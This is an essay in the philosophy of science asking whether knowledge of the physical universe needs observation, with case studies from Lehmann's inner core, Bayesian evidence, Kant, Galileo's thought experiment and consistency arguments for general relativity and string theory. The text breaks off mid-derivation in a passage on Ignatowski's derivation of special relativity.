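# Does understanding the physical universe require observation, or can inference and modelling suffice?

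## What exactly is the question?

The Earth's inner core is a ball, mostly of iron and nickel, with a radius of about 1,220 kilometres. Nobody has seen it or brought up a sample of it. The Danish seismologist Inge Lehmann inferred its existence from earthquake waves in 1936, and geophysicists today do not seriously doubt it. The inner core is an example of a general question in the philosophy of science, which is how much of our knowledge of nature must come from observation and how much can come from reasoning, theory and calculation. People who ask this question often mean quite different things by it, and the inner core helps to tell them apart.

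An earthquake sends two kinds of wave through the body of the planet. Pressure waves squeeze and stretch the material along their direction of travel, while shear waves shift it sideways. The theory of elastic materials gives the speed of each, which Miyake, in *Progress in Seismology*, writes as

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{K + \tfrac{4}{3}\mu}{\rho}}, \qquad \beta = \sqrt{\frac{\mu}{\rho}}$$

Here α is the speed of pressure waves, β the speed of shear waves and ρ the density of the material. K measures how strongly the material resists compression, and μ how strongly it resists a change of shape. A liquid does not resist a change of shape, so its μ is zero and no shear wave can cross it. In 1926 the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys concluded that the Earth has a liquid core, which would explain why shear waves failed to reach the far side of the planet (Boatman, 2023, *September 1936*).

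A liquid core also slows and bends pressure waves, which should leave a band of the Earth's surface that they do not reach. In the model of a mantle around a liquid core, this band lay between about 102 and 143 degrees from the earthquake, measured as an angle at the centre of the Earth. But stations inside the band recorded pressure waves. The German seismologist Beno Gutenberg drew them on a chart in 1928 and labelled them "bent waves", with a question mark that Hjortenberg (2009), in *Inge Lehmann's work materials and seismological epistolary archive*, takes as a sign of real doubt. Better instruments then recorded the waves more clearly, especially after a New Zealand earthquake in June 1929.

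In *Seismology in the Days of Old*, Lehmann (1987) describes how she next calculated the arrivals for a deliberately crude globe, in which pressure waves travel at 10 kilometres per second in the mantle and at 8 in a core five ninths as wide as the whole. In that globe no wave surfaced between 112 and 154 degrees. She then put a smaller sphere inside the core and let waves travel through it slightly faster, at 8.6 kilometres per second. Waves that met the small sphere changed course, and some now surfaced inside the gap. Because the speed was constant within each layer, the waves travelled through each one in a straight line, and the calculation needed only trigonometry.

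Lehmann did not claim much in her 1936 paper. She called the data "quite insufficient", in a passage reprinted in the Niels Bohr Institute's *'P' eller opdagelsen af Jordens kerne*, and asked other investigators to look into the matter. Gutenberg and his colleague Charles Richter accepted the inner core in 1938, though with wave speeds very different from hers, and Jeffreys followed in 1939. Both the Niels Bohr Institute and Boatman credit her with a *solid* inner core. Hjortenberg, who knew her and helped her write her last paper, points out that her model did not specify whether the inner core is solid or fluid, and that others argued for solidity later.

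Whether people know about the inner core by observation depends on what the word means. In the broad sense that suits most modern science, an observation is any causal interaction with a system, through the senses or an instrument, that leaves a record carrying information about it. Waves passed through the inner core and shook seismographs in Europe, so by this standard seismologists observed it. An older usage reserves the word for what a person perceives, and by that standard Lehmann observed marks on paper and inferred everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives a good reason to prefer the broad sense, or else to drop the word and speak of data. Researchers learn from something like a brain scan mainly because the record is causally connected to the brain in the right way, and much less because somebody looks at the picture.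 The choice of label makes no substantive difference, since both usages describe the same events.

### Four claims about observation

Someone who holds that knowledge of nature requires observation may mean any of the following.

1. Someone must observe something.
2. The observation must be direct, with few or no inferential steps between the record and the thing it is about.
3. The observation must be the knower's own.
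4. The observation must include intervention: somebody must set a variable from outside and record what follows, as opposed to watching it vary by itself.

If each line adds its condition to the lines above, the requirements get stronger down the list. A person could also accept some conditions without others, for example by insisting on experiments but not caring who performs them.

The weakest claim is that someone must observe something. Its opponents think that some knowledge of nature is a priori, meaning that a person can justify it without appeal to observation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* (2004), rationalists about the external world claim that people know some truths about it innately or by reason alone, and that this knowledge is superior to anything the senses provide. Empiricists claim that experience is the only source of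 information about the world beyond our own minds, and that reason by itself reveals only how our ideas relate to one another. The example of the inner core does not decide between these views, but it fits the weakest claim because almost everything people know about the deep Earth comes from seismic waves recorded at the surface, as Miyake notes in *The Structure and Growth of Evidence about the Earth's Deep Interior*.

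The other claims fit it badly. Directness is a matter of degree, and philosophers dispute where to draw the line, but Lehmann's evidence was very indirect. She had to pick a wave out of a tangled trace, identify its type and work out its path before she could ask what lay along it. Expectations could affect the first step, and Lehmann warns against reading waves into a record where existing tables place them.

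She also relied on others to make the observations. The stations belonged to many institutions, and she worked from borrowed records or copies of them. She insisted on reading these herself because the published readings were often poor. Nearly everyone else who knows about the inner core has never read a seismogram.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a berry to illustrate the usual contrast between observation and experiment, which involves intervention. Looking at the berry's colour on the vine is observing in the ordinary sense, while pressing out the juice and testing it with reagents for copper is experimenting. The New Zealand earthquake was not an experiment, because nobody set it off to study the result.

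If seismologists do know that there is an inner core, then knowledge does not always require direct observation, personal observation or intervention. A defender of those requirements can reasonably reply that somebody saw the traces with their own eyes, and that the formulas for wave speed contain K and μ, which physicists can measure by intervening on laboratory samples, squeezing and twisting them. "Knowledge requires intervention" may therefore mean either that someone must have intervened on the very thing in question, or that the grounds for believing in it must include an intervention somewhere. The inner core counts against only the first reading. The requirement of directness is ambiguous in the same way.

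A further question is how much observation knowledge requires, since a person can consistently hold that some is indispensable and that very little is enough. Lehmann's case could support either the view that very little is enough or the view that much more is needed. Her argument relied heavily on one earthquake, which seems like very little. But the records came from an international system of stations that had taken decades to build (the British Association for the Advancement of Science had arranged for instruments at 22 stations around the world by 1898), and she could recognise an unexplained wave only because other people had already charted the ordinary ones. Anyone counting the observations behind a conclusion therefore has to specify whether they are including the ones behind the background knowledge.

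### What kind of knowledge

The question also depends on whether observation is supposed to be needed for finding a hypothesis or for justifying it. In 1906 the British geologist Richard Oldham argued that the Earth has a central core two fifths as wide as the planet. He based this on a sudden delay in the arrival of shear waves at distances beyond about 120 degrees. The next year Emil Wiechert and Karl Zoeppritz, at Göttingen, objected that he had confused two waves, and that the late arrivals had bounced off the Earth's surface on the way. According to Miyake, the modern view is that they were right. The Earth does have a core, though, so Oldham had found a true hypothesis but supported it with a misreading. Someone who says that pure thought can discover things about nature may mean only that thought can come up with the right hypothesis, which hardly anyone denies. The controversial claim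 is that thought can also show the hypothesis to be right.

The distinction between laws and particular facts matters just as much. Laws describe how any system of a certain kind behaves, while particular facts concern which systems exist and what state they are in. The two formulas for wave speed are laws, or follow from laws, but the existence of this planet's inner core is a particular fact. Lehmann's two imaginary globes, one with an inner core and one without, obey the same laws, and her trigonometry could establish only which arrivals each globe would produce. She needed the records from 1929 to tell which globe was more like the Earth. Someone could therefore be optimistic about reaching the laws by reasoning and still think that reasoning alone cannot reveal what is inside the Earth.

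Finally, understanding why something is so takes more than knowing that it is so. Gutenberg knew that waves arrived in the empty band years before anyone understood why. The philosopher Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a consistent explanation of it that fits the evidence and is based on a theory intelligible to them. He calls a theory intelligible when its users have the skill to work with it. One test is whether they can see roughly what follows from the theory without an exact calculation. Lehmann's crude globe may have done more for understanding, by that test, than for knowledge. Its wave speeds were badly off, but anyone who follows the drawing can see how a sphere where waves travel fast, inside one where they travel slowly, sends waves into the empty band.

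### Inference and evidence

Philosophers commonly sort the steps from evidence to conclusion into three types, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the standard definitions. In a deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. For example, liquids carry no shear waves and Earth's outer core is liquid, so the outer core carries no shear waves. An induction, in the narrow sense, extends an observed frequency to new cases without guaranteeing the result. For example, every sample of pure lead tested so far has melted near 327.5 °C, so the next one will too. Inference to the best explanation, also called abduction, moves from evidence to the hypothesis that would best explain it. The physicist J. J. Thomson reasoned this way when he found that electric and magnetic forces deflect cathode rays just as they would deflect negatively charged bodies, and concluded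 that the rays are streams of negatively charged particles.

Lehmann's argument is the same type as Thomson's, although much of it was deductive. She deduced what each globe would produce, and then suggested that the observations were "more easily explained" if the Earth has an inner core. A well-known weakness of such inferences is that the best available explanation may be, in the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's phrase, "the best of a bad lot". For some years seismologists attributed the stray waves to diffraction, the spreading of a wave around the edge of an obstacle, because nobody had offered a better explanation.

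None of this says how strongly a given piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. Bayes' rule does, at least for a reasoner who can put probabilities on the hypotheses. In its odds form, for hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence e, it reads

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid e)}{P(H_2 \mid e)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(e \mid H_1)}{P(e \mid H_2)}$$

The left side is the odds between the hypotheses given the evidence. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, meaning the reasoner's odds before seeing the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if H₁ is true divided by its probability if H₂ is true. Suppose, to use an invented number, that waves as strong as those of 1929 are eight times as probable under the inner-core hypothesis as under the diffraction hypothesis. A seismologist who started at even odds should then favour the inner core by eight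 to one. A sceptic who started at sixteen to one against it should move to two to one against. The same record multiplies both people's odds by eight, but they still disagree about which hypothesis is more probable.

Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a natural measure of the strength of evidence, because it lets us add successive pieces of evidence instead of multiplying them. In base 2, the unit is the bit. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another, so the invented factor of eight equals three bits.

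Bits measure how much evidence a problem requires. If a geophysicist divides the possible radii of the inner core into 1,024 intervals and considers each equally likely, a measurement that rules out half of them provides one bit and leaves 512. A second such measurement leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one, because 2^10 = 1,024. Identifying the right interval therefore takes 10 bits. Identifying one of a million equally likely hypotheses would take only about 20, so a few well-chosen observations can in principle settle a great deal.

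Real measurements seldom rule anything out with certainty, so the geophysicist needs somewhat more evidence. The correct interval starts at odds of 1 to 1,023 against all its rivals combined. Ten bits of noisy evidence in its favour multiply those odds by 1,024, which makes them roughly even. The geophysicist would then have a serious candidate but could not yet be confident of it. Seven more bits would bring the odds to about 128 to 1 in its favour.

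The same arithmetic shows when an observation is worthless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Data that every hypothesis predicts equally well undermine none of them. The likelihood ratio is then 1, the odds stay the same, and the data supply zero bits, however numerous or precise they are. Lehmann's pressure-wave data could not settle whether the inner core is solid for this reason. By the formula for α, pressure waves speed up in the inner core if it resists a change of shape, as a solid does, but also if it is a liquid that resists compression more strongly for its density. Travel times alone fit either case, and timing a thousand more earthquakes in the same way would not have separated them without a further premise about the material or a different kind of measurement.

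## Can anything about nature be known by reasoning alone?

Hardly anyone thinks reasoning alone could establish a particular fact, such as the radius of the Earth's inner core. People disagree much more about whether it could establish laws of nature. Some rationalists have held that we can know at least some of these laws, or the principles behind them, just by thinking. Empiricists have a short argument against this view.

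1. A person who only reasons can rule out a description of nature only by finding a contradiction in it.
2. Many descriptions of nature, with quite different laws, contain no contradiction.
3. So a person who only reasons cannot tell which of these descriptions is true.

In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, the philosopher of science John Norton assumes something like the first premise, that pure thought cannot produce knowledge "aside, perhaps, from logical truths". He says he is not arguing for empiricism, only treating it as the default position in his field. A rationalist can therefore reject either premise, and people have tried rejecting each.

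The claim that many descriptions are consistent is easy to support, because it takes only examples. Imagine a universe that contains two bodies and nothing else. They attract each other with Newton's force,

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Given a suitable start, they circle each other in ellipses for ever, and a mathematician can calculate where each of them is at any moment.

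The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. Its imaginary universe is an endless grid of square cells, each live or dead, and time moves in steps. At each step a live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are live. Mathematicians call any grid that updates by such a rule a cellular automaton. If the only live cells are three in a row, the two at the ends have one live neighbour each, so they die. The middle one has two and survives. The cells directly above and below it have three each, so they come to life. The row has become a column, the next step turns it back into a row, and the pattern alternates like this for ever.

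Neither calculation produces a contradiction, such as a body in two places at once or a cell that is both live and dead. Yet the two universes are very different. Space is continuous in Newton's universe and divided into squares on the grid. Newton's gravity acts instantly over any distance, while an influence on the grid travels at most one cell per step. Physicists are confident that the real universe does not follow Newton's laws exactly because of what they have observed, not because they found a contradiction in his theory. For example, Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than the theory predicts.

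Anyone who reasons knows without looking that at least one reasoner exists, so reasoning can exclude universes with nobody in them, however consistent they are. These might include both universes above. But this does not exclude much, since larger patterns on Conway's grid can carry out any computation that a digital computer can, and nobody has shown that a reasoner could not be such a pattern. It does suggest a more ambitious idea, that a person might be able to rule out every universe that nobody could experience.

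### Kant on what experience requires

Immanuel Kant built a theory on an idea of this kind in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He agreed that logic alone rules out only contradictions, and he noted that the idea of two straight lines enclosing a figure contains no contradiction, although Euclid's geometry forbids it. But he thought that people also know in advance what form their experience must take. In his view, the human mind arranges whatever it perceives in a space that obeys Euclid's geometry, so everything anyone will ever perceive must obey it too. He called such principles synthetic a priori, where "synthetic" means that denying them involves no contradiction.

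Kant treated the conservation of matter in a similar way in the *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science* (1786). Roughly, he argued that people can recognise a change only against something that lasts, so nature must contain something whose total quantity never grows or shrinks. He took this to be matter.

Neither example has held up well. Around 1830 Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai published geometries in which many lines through a point can be parallel to a given line. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami modelled the new geometry inside Euclid's, so any contradiction in the new one would also be a contradiction in the old. This was compatible with Kant's view, since he had never claimed that denying Euclid was contradictory. General relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time, was a more serious problem. Two rays of light can leave a distant quasar,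 pass on opposite sides of a galaxy and meet again at the Earth, and astronomers have photographed the resulting double images since 1979. In Einstein's theory such rays enclose a figure even though they follow the straightest paths available to light.

Contrary to Kant's claim, matter does not always last. The Sun loses about four million tonnes of mass every second by shining, and an electron that meets its antiparticle can vanish and leave only light. A Kantian may fairly reply that energy lasts even where matter does not, but we learned which quantity to count from experiments. Kant's argument about what experience requires showed at most that something must last, and he wrongly took that to be matter.

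Some defenders of Kant say Euclid's geometry still describes the space people can picture. They may be right, but that is a claim about human minds, and Kant wanted his claim to cover everything in nature that people can perceive.

In *The Theory of Relativity and A Priori Knowledge* (1920), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued that Kant had run together two ideas of the a priori: a principle that holds for all time, and a principle that a theory needs before it can describe its objects at all. Reichenbach thought that relativity refuted only the first. Michael Friedman developed this view in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001), and Newton's law of gravitation illustrates it. An astronomer who tests the law compares a planet's actual acceleration with the predicted one. Acceleration is a departure from steady motion in a straight line, so the test presupposes a geometry, which defines straight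 lines, and Newton's laws of motion, which describe how a body moves when no force acts on it. Without those principles, nobody could say what would count as evidence for or against the law of gravitation. In general relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces and the principle that freely falling bodies follow the straightest paths play the same role.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine would have objected that scientists can give up any statement when predictions fail, so no sharp line separates a framework from the claims inside it. Friedman answers that the claims depend on the framework, not the other way round. Nobody could write down Einstein's equations without the mathematics of curved spaces, which mathematicians had developed decades earlier. Friedman seems right, and it means that scientists do not test all their beliefs in the same way. But his view does little to help the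 rationalist answer the empiricist argument. If a principle can be a priori in one framework and absent from the next, someone still has to find out which framework fits nature, and physicists abandoned Newton's partly because of their measurements.

### Descartes' collisions and Eddington's number

Another way to challenge the empiricist is to do physics by reasoning and get it right. René Descartes tried this in his *Principles of Philosophy* (1644). He argued that a moving body left to itself continues in a straight line because God preserves motion in matter with "unchangingness and simplicity" (translation reprinted in *Rationalism examples*, 2022). The law is correct, and Newton adopted a version of it.

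Descartes then used the same starting point to derive seven rules for collisions. Under the fourth, a smaller body can never move a larger one that is at rest, however fast it comes, and simply bounces back at its original speed. Descartes measured the quantity of motion by multiplying a body's size by its speed, ignoring direction, and he thought the larger body's resistance would always be too great for the smaller one to overcome. In fact, if a hard, springy ball of one kilogram hits a similar stationary ball of two kilograms head-on at 3 metres per second, the heavier ball moves off at about 2 metres per second and the lighter one bounces back at about 1.

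Descartes knew that everyday collisions seem to break his rules of collision. He replied that the rules hold for perfectly hard bodies isolated from all others. Nobody ever encounters such bodies, so observation can't refute the rules, but the rules also don't apply to any actual collision.

Reasoning could have shown that something was wrong with Descartes' collision rules, provided that it started from the premise that collisions follow the same laws on a steadily moving boat as on the shore. People had learned this from experience with moving boats. Under Descartes' fourth rule, a small body that strikes a larger one at rest separates from it. Under his fifth, a large body that strikes a smaller one at rest moves off together with it. But a collision of the first kind looks like the second from a boat moving steadily at the small body's initial velocity, because the small body appears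 to be at rest and the large one approaches it. The two rules therefore give conflicting results for the same collision. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens used imaginary boats in this way to find the correct rules.

The British astrophysicist Arthur Eddington wanted to derive the fine-structure constant, α, which measures how strongly electrically charged particles interact. The constant has no units, so its value is the same whether physicists measure in metres or in feet, and this makes a purely mathematical origin seem possible. From 1929 until his death in 1944, Eddington worked on what Kragh (2015), in *On Arthur Eddington's Theory of Everything*, describes as a highly ambitious theory of fundamental physics. At first he equated 1/α with a count of algebraic elements, the 16 × 17 / 2 = 136 independent entries in a symmetric table with 16 rows and 16 columns.

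Measurements did not agree with Eddington's value of 136. Kilmister (2009), in *Electric charge*, notes that Eddington knew of the mismatch by 1936. He had found a reason to add one, which made it 137. The measured value is about 137.036, and experiments now fix it to better than one part in a billion, so 137 is also wrong. Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence. If a method can produce 136 and then, after one more consideration, 137, a match with either number is not very surprising even if the method is unsound, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1.

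Others have tried since. *Attempts at a determination of the fine-structure constant from first principles* (2014) still calls a workable formula "extremely elusive". When the mathematician Michael Atiyah proposed a derivation in 2018, the physicist Sean Carroll wrote in *Atiyah and the Fine-Structure Constant* (Preposterous Universe, 2018) that the project seemed misguided to him, though he allowed that Atiyah might be onto something. One difficulty is that the interaction's strength depends on the particles' energy. At the energies of large particle colliders, 1/α is closer to 128, so anyone who derives 137.036 from pure mathematics also has to explain why the mathematics gives the low-energy value.

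Descartes derived a true law and a false rule from the same premises, with the same confidence, and nothing in the derivations shows which is true. This should worry a rationalist more than the failures above, which do not prove that nobody could succeed.

### Galileo's tied stones

James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, thinks that Galileo did succeed. Aristotle held that a body falls through a given medium at a speed proportional to its weight. In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo argues against this without dropping anything.

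1. Suppose that Aristotle is right. A stone of weight 8 falls with speed 8, and a stone of weight 4 with speed 4.
2. When a fast body and a slow body are joined, each affects the other, and the pair falls at a speed between the two.
3. Tie the stones together. The pair must fall at a speed between 4 and 8, which is slower than the large stone alone.
4. But the pair has weight 12, so on Aristotle's theory it must fall with speed 12, which is faster than the large stone alone.
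5. Nothing can fall both slower and faster than the large stone, so Aristotle is wrong.
6. The contradiction disappears if both stones and the pair all fall at the same speed. So all bodies fall equally fast.

Brown accepts the whole argument, including the last step, and calls the result a priori knowledge of nature. His reasons are that Galileo used no new data in moving from Aristotle's theory to his own, and that Galileo's conclusion is not a truth of logic. It is logically possible for bodies to fall at speeds that depend on their colour, with red things faster than blue ones. Tying two red things together does not make anything redder, so no contradiction would follow. Brown suggests that people can perceive laws of nature with the mind's eye, much as the logician Kurt Gödel thought they perceive mathematical objects. He admits that the case is "not yet a completely decisive argument".

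Norton thinks that Galileo gave an ordinary argument in picturesque form, and that its premises either came from experience or need support from it. Given the premise about joined bodies, the argument does refute Aristotle's theory. But El Skaf (2018), in *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*, sets out Norton's point that moving from this refutation to a new law requires a hidden premise, that the speed of a falling body depends only on its weight.

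A simpler version shows how much work the hidden premise does. Giovanni Battista Benedetti imagined in 1553 two equal bricks that fall first separately and then joined. Suppose that speed depends on weight alone, and write v(w) for the speed of a body of weight w. Each brick falls with speed v(w). The joined pair must fall at a speed between v(w) and v(w), so

$$v(2w) = v(w)$$

Adding more bricks doesn't change how fast they fall. So if speed depends only on weight, it must be the same for every weight, and everything falls at the same speed. This deduction is valid, but someone still has to establish that speed depends only on weight.

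In air it is false. Norton (1996), in *Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought?*, imagines a gold nugget tied to a parachute of thin gold leaf. The pair falls more slowly than the nugget, and no contradiction follows, because shape matters as well as weight. Brown would set air aside, but the premise could also have been false in a vacuum. In Newton's physics a body has a gravitational mass m_g, which fixes how hard gravity pulls it, and an inertial mass m_i, which fixes how hard it is to accelerate. Two bodies tied together fall with acceleration

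$$a = g\,\frac{m_{g1} + m_{g2}}{m_{i1} + m_{i2}}$$

where g is the acceleration of a body whose two masses are equal. Suppose that gold had 1.1 units of gravitational mass for each unit of inertial mass, and copper had 1.0. Gold would then fall with 10 per cent more acceleration than copper, and a pair with equal inertial masses of each would come out in between, at 1.05. This agrees with the premise about joined bodies and contradicts nothing. Galileo could not have excluded such a world by tying things together. Experimenters have since compared many materials and found no difference, most precisely with titanium and platinum cylinders on a satellite, where the two agreed to within a few parts in 10^15.

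Galileo's own history is also evidence against Brown's view. El Skaf points out that Galileo restricted the argument to bodies of the same material, and that he had already used it in a manuscript of about 1590. In that manuscript he went on to propose that bodies in a vacuum fall at speeds proportional to their weight for a given volume, so that gold would fall faster than copper. The tied stones do not conflict with that theory. By 1638 Galileo had changed his mind, and he gave different reasons, which relied on observation. In mercury, gold sinks while other metals float, but in air a gold ball that falls 100 cubits beats a copper one by less than four fingers. The difference shrinks as the medium gets thinner, so Galileo thought it "highly probable" that there would be none in a vacuum. He added that a lead ball pulls further and further ahead of an inflated bladder the longer they fall.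 He argued that a constant difference in material should produce a constant ratio of distances, so the growing gap must come from air resistance. If the thought experiment had let Galileo see the law, it is odd that he held a contrary law for years while already knowing the same thought experiment.

Even the premise that a joined pair falls at an intermediate speed is not exactly true. A falling stone also pulls the Earth towards it, so the two approach each other with acceleration G(M + m)/r², where M is the Earth's mass, m is the stone's and r is the distance between their centres. A heavier stone dropped on its own therefore meets the ground very slightly sooner than a lighter one, and a tied pair meets it sooner than either stone would alone. For a one-kilogram stone the effect is about one part in 6 × 10^24. This is too small to notice, but it shows that the premise is an approximate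 fact about the world.

An Aristotelian could also refuse to count two stones joined by a string as one body of weight 12. Strohminger (2021) notes in *Two ways of imagining Galileo's experiment* that, on the standard interpretation, Galileo is attacking a principle that uses "body" in an extremely broad sense.

Gendler (1998), in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment*, takes a position between Brown and Norton. She locates the contradiction in three claims: a joined body has an intermediate speed, weights add up, and speed is proportional to weight. These claims conflict because a quantity that averages when bodies are joined cannot be proportional to one that adds. Unlike Brown, she thinks the thought experiment establishes no more than that natural speed is independent of weight. But unlike Norton, she thinks that reasoning about particular imagined objects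 can justify a conclusion that a plain argument from the same information would not, because the imagined case leads people to reorganise their concepts. Norton replies that plain arguments do this too. Bertrand Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is just an argument, and it forced mathematicians to revise their concept of a set. The disagreement matters for how thought experiments persuade, but neither Gendler nor Norton offers a source of knowledge about nature that does not depend on experience.

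Brown also argues that Galileo's pattern of reasoning works against any theory on which speed is proportional to an additive property, whether weight, volume or something nobody has thought of, and that this goes far beyond anything people have observed. Brown is right about that, but the generality is mathematical. We can use the reasoning to rule out some combinations of assumptions as impossible, but not to find out which of the possible ones is true of nature.

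If thought experiments sometimes let people see laws, people also need a way to tell when they only seem to see one. Norton collects pairs of thought experiments with opposite results. In 1912 Einstein imagined measuring a spinning disk with short rods. Under special relativity, his 1905 theory, moving rods shrink along their direction of motion, so more of them fit around the rim, while those laid along a radius keep their length. At a rim speed of 60 per cent of the speed of light, the rods shrink to 80 per cent of their length, and the circumference is about 3.93 times the diameter instead of 3.14. Joseph Petzold imagined the same disk as a nest of rings, each of which shrinks around its circumference, and got less than 3.14. Vladimir Varićak imagined copying marks from the disk onto paper at rest and got exactly 3.14. All three are easy to picture, so to find out which is right, a person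 has to examine the assumptions one at a time, as with any argument. People know that their eyes work badly in the dark, but Brown gives no comparable account of when the mind's eye fails.

Norton therefore has the better account of this case. Galileo's thought experiment about falling stones does not give us a priori knowledge of a law of nature, though Norton has not proved that such knowledge is impossible.

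### When consistency seems to leave only one theory

In 1964 the American physicist Steven Weinberg published a derivation of the premise missing from Galileo's argument, the equality of gravitational and inertial mass. Others have argued that all of general relativity follows from similar considerations. If so, perhaps far fewer descriptions of nature are consistent than the examples of the orbiting bodies and the grid suggest.

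In quantum mechanics, forces arise from the exchange of particles. Special relativity sorts possible particles by mass and spin, a built-in angular momentum that comes in fixed amounts. According to *Historical and Philosophical Insights about General Relativity and Space-time from Particle Physics* (2019), Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli found in 1939 that Einstein's equations for weak gravity in empty space are exactly those of a massless particle of spin 2, which physicists call the graviton.

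Weinberg considered a collision in which a graviton of very low energy also comes out. The probability of this depends on how strongly each of the other particles interacts with gravitons. Call this strength g_i for particle number i, and call its energy and momentum together p_i. Weinberg showed that the prediction is the same for all observers, as special relativity demands, only if

$$\sum_{\text{out}} g_i\,p_i = \sum_{\text{in}} g_i\,p_i$$

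Energy and momentum are conserved in every collision, so it is also true that

$$\sum_{\text{out}} p_i = \sum_{\text{in}} p_i$$

Particles can collide at many different angles and speeds, and both equations can hold in every case only if all the g_i are equal. Gravity must then act on everything in proportion to its energy and momentum, so gold and copper must fall at the same rate.

Stanley Deser's 1970 argument starts with a weak spin-2 field in the flat spacetime of special relativity, which gravity does not yet curve. The field's equations are consistent only if its source is conserved, and the natural source is the energy and momentum of matter. But matter that feels the field exchanges energy with it, so only the total for matter and field together is conserved. The field must therefore act as a source for itself. This adds a term to the equations, which brings more energy that must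 also act as a source, and so on without end. Deser found a way to sum the series, and the result was general relativity. *Einstein's Equations for Spin 2 Mass 0 from Noether's Converse Hilbertian Assertion* (2016) quotes the physicist Peter van Nieuwenhuizen as saying that "general relativity follows from special relativity by excluding ghosts". A ghost here is a kind of particle that would give a theory negative energies or probabilities.

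Physicists disagree about whether the result is unique. *Beyond the Cosmological Standard Model* (2014) presents Einstein's gravity as the only possible low-energy theory of an interacting massless particle of this type and says that several people have proved it. *Time and causality in quantum gravity* (2026) agrees that the dynamics are unique, but adds that the argument does not fully account for how the theory ties gravity to the geometry of spacetime. *Causality as a guiding principle for physics beyond General Relativity* (2025) describes Deser's proof as one of existence only, and treats uniqueness as still an open question after criticism by Thanu Padmanabhan. *Unimodular gravity and general relativity from graviton self-interactions* (2014) considers unimodular gravity, a close relative of general relativity, alongside Einstein's theory as a product of the same kind of self-interaction.

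Hertzberg and Sandora (2017), in *General Relativity from Causality*, point out a further gap. If the equations may contain higher derivatives, which make forces depend on finer details of how a field varies, then other consistent-looking theories of massless spin-2 particles exist. These theories allow any number of kinds of graviton and need not make all bodies fall alike. Hertzberg and Sandora find that they let signals travel faster than light, and exclude them for that reason. This is reasonable, but it is an additional premise, since Newton's theory lets signals travel infinitely fast without contradicting itself.

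String theory has prompted an even more ambitious programme. In string theory the fundamental objects are tiny vibrating strings, and no experiment has yet tested it. In the "bootstrap" approach, physicists write down general requirements and look for every theory that meets them. They usually work with scattering amplitudes, the functions that give the probability of each outcome when particles collide. Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025), in *Strings from Almost Nothing*, argue that a few simple assumptions lead to the amplitudes of string theory, of which the best known is

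$$A(s,t) = \frac{\Gamma(-s)\,\Gamma(-t)}{\Gamma(-s-t)}$$

Here s is the square of the collision energy, t is the momentum that passes between the particles, and Γ is a standard function that extends the factorial.

The argument starts from requirements that most physicists accept: the probabilities of all outcomes add up to one, interactions are local, and the laws agree with special relativity. The probability of a collision's outcome is calculated from an amplitude, which depends on the collision energy, through s, and on the momentum exchanged, through t. The amplitude has spikes at the energies where a collision can create a heavier particle, and the strength of each spike depends on t. At very high energies the amplitude behaves like (−s) raised to a power α(t). When α(t) is a whole number, this formula is too smooth to allow an endless series of spikes, so the strengths of the high-energy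 spikes must fall to zero at certain negative values of t.

Cheung and colleagues add two assumptions to get from these compulsory zeros to string theory. One is that α(t) decreases without limit as t becomes more negative, so that the amplitude can fall off faster than any power of the energy. The other is that the spikes have no zeros except the compulsory ones. Under these assumptions, α(t) must be a straight line, and the string amplitude is the only one possible.

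The title, *Strings from Almost Nothing*, overstates the result. Quantum field theory, the framework behind every confirmed theory of particle physics, does not satisfy the fall-off assumption, which therefore already favours strings over their main rival. Cheung and colleagues say that extra zeros "are not inconsistent", and they discuss other amplitudes, from earlier papers, that also have the compulsory zeros at high energy. The calculation also includes only the simplest quantum contributions. The history of the subject gives some reason for caution too, because an earlier argument for uniqueness depended on a conjecture about zeros that physicists now know to be false in general.

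In place of these assumptions, *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes* (2026) considers collisions that involve six particles as well as four, and assumes maximal supersymmetry, the largest possible symmetry between particles of matter and particles of force. These conditions confine the leading coefficients of the amplitude to small regions around their values in string theory. But exact supersymmetry would give the electron a partner with the same mass and a different spin, which experimenters would have found long ago. Nature could be supersymmetric only in some hidden or broken way.

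So the bootstrap results show that few descriptions of nature, perhaps only one, satisfy a particular list of requirements, but descriptions that fail those requirements can still be consistent. Even if physicists removed every doubtful item from the list, the orbiting bodies and the grid would still be free of contradiction. So would a universe containing only light passing freely through empty space, which obeys special relativity and quantum mechanics but has no gravity.

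The remaining items on the list draw on experiments and astronomical observations. Physicists infer that the graviton has no mass because gravity acts across enormous distances, and that it has spin 2 because a spin-1 particle would make like masses repel and a spin-0 particle would not bend starlight. Quantum mechanics grew out of measurements of the light from glowing bodies and atoms. In 2001, Lucien Hardy derived its mathematical core from five plausible axioms, but classical probability theory satisfies four of them, and the fifth, which requires continuous changes between certain states, is not a truth of logic.

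Special relativity shows most clearly where the reasoning runs out. In 1910 Vladimir Ignatowski set out to derive it from the principle that the laws are the same for all observers in steady motion, without assuming anything about light. With the further assumption that space and time are uniform, this approach gives a rule for combining two speeds u and v in the same direction:

$$w = \frac{u + v}{1 + \kappa uv}$$

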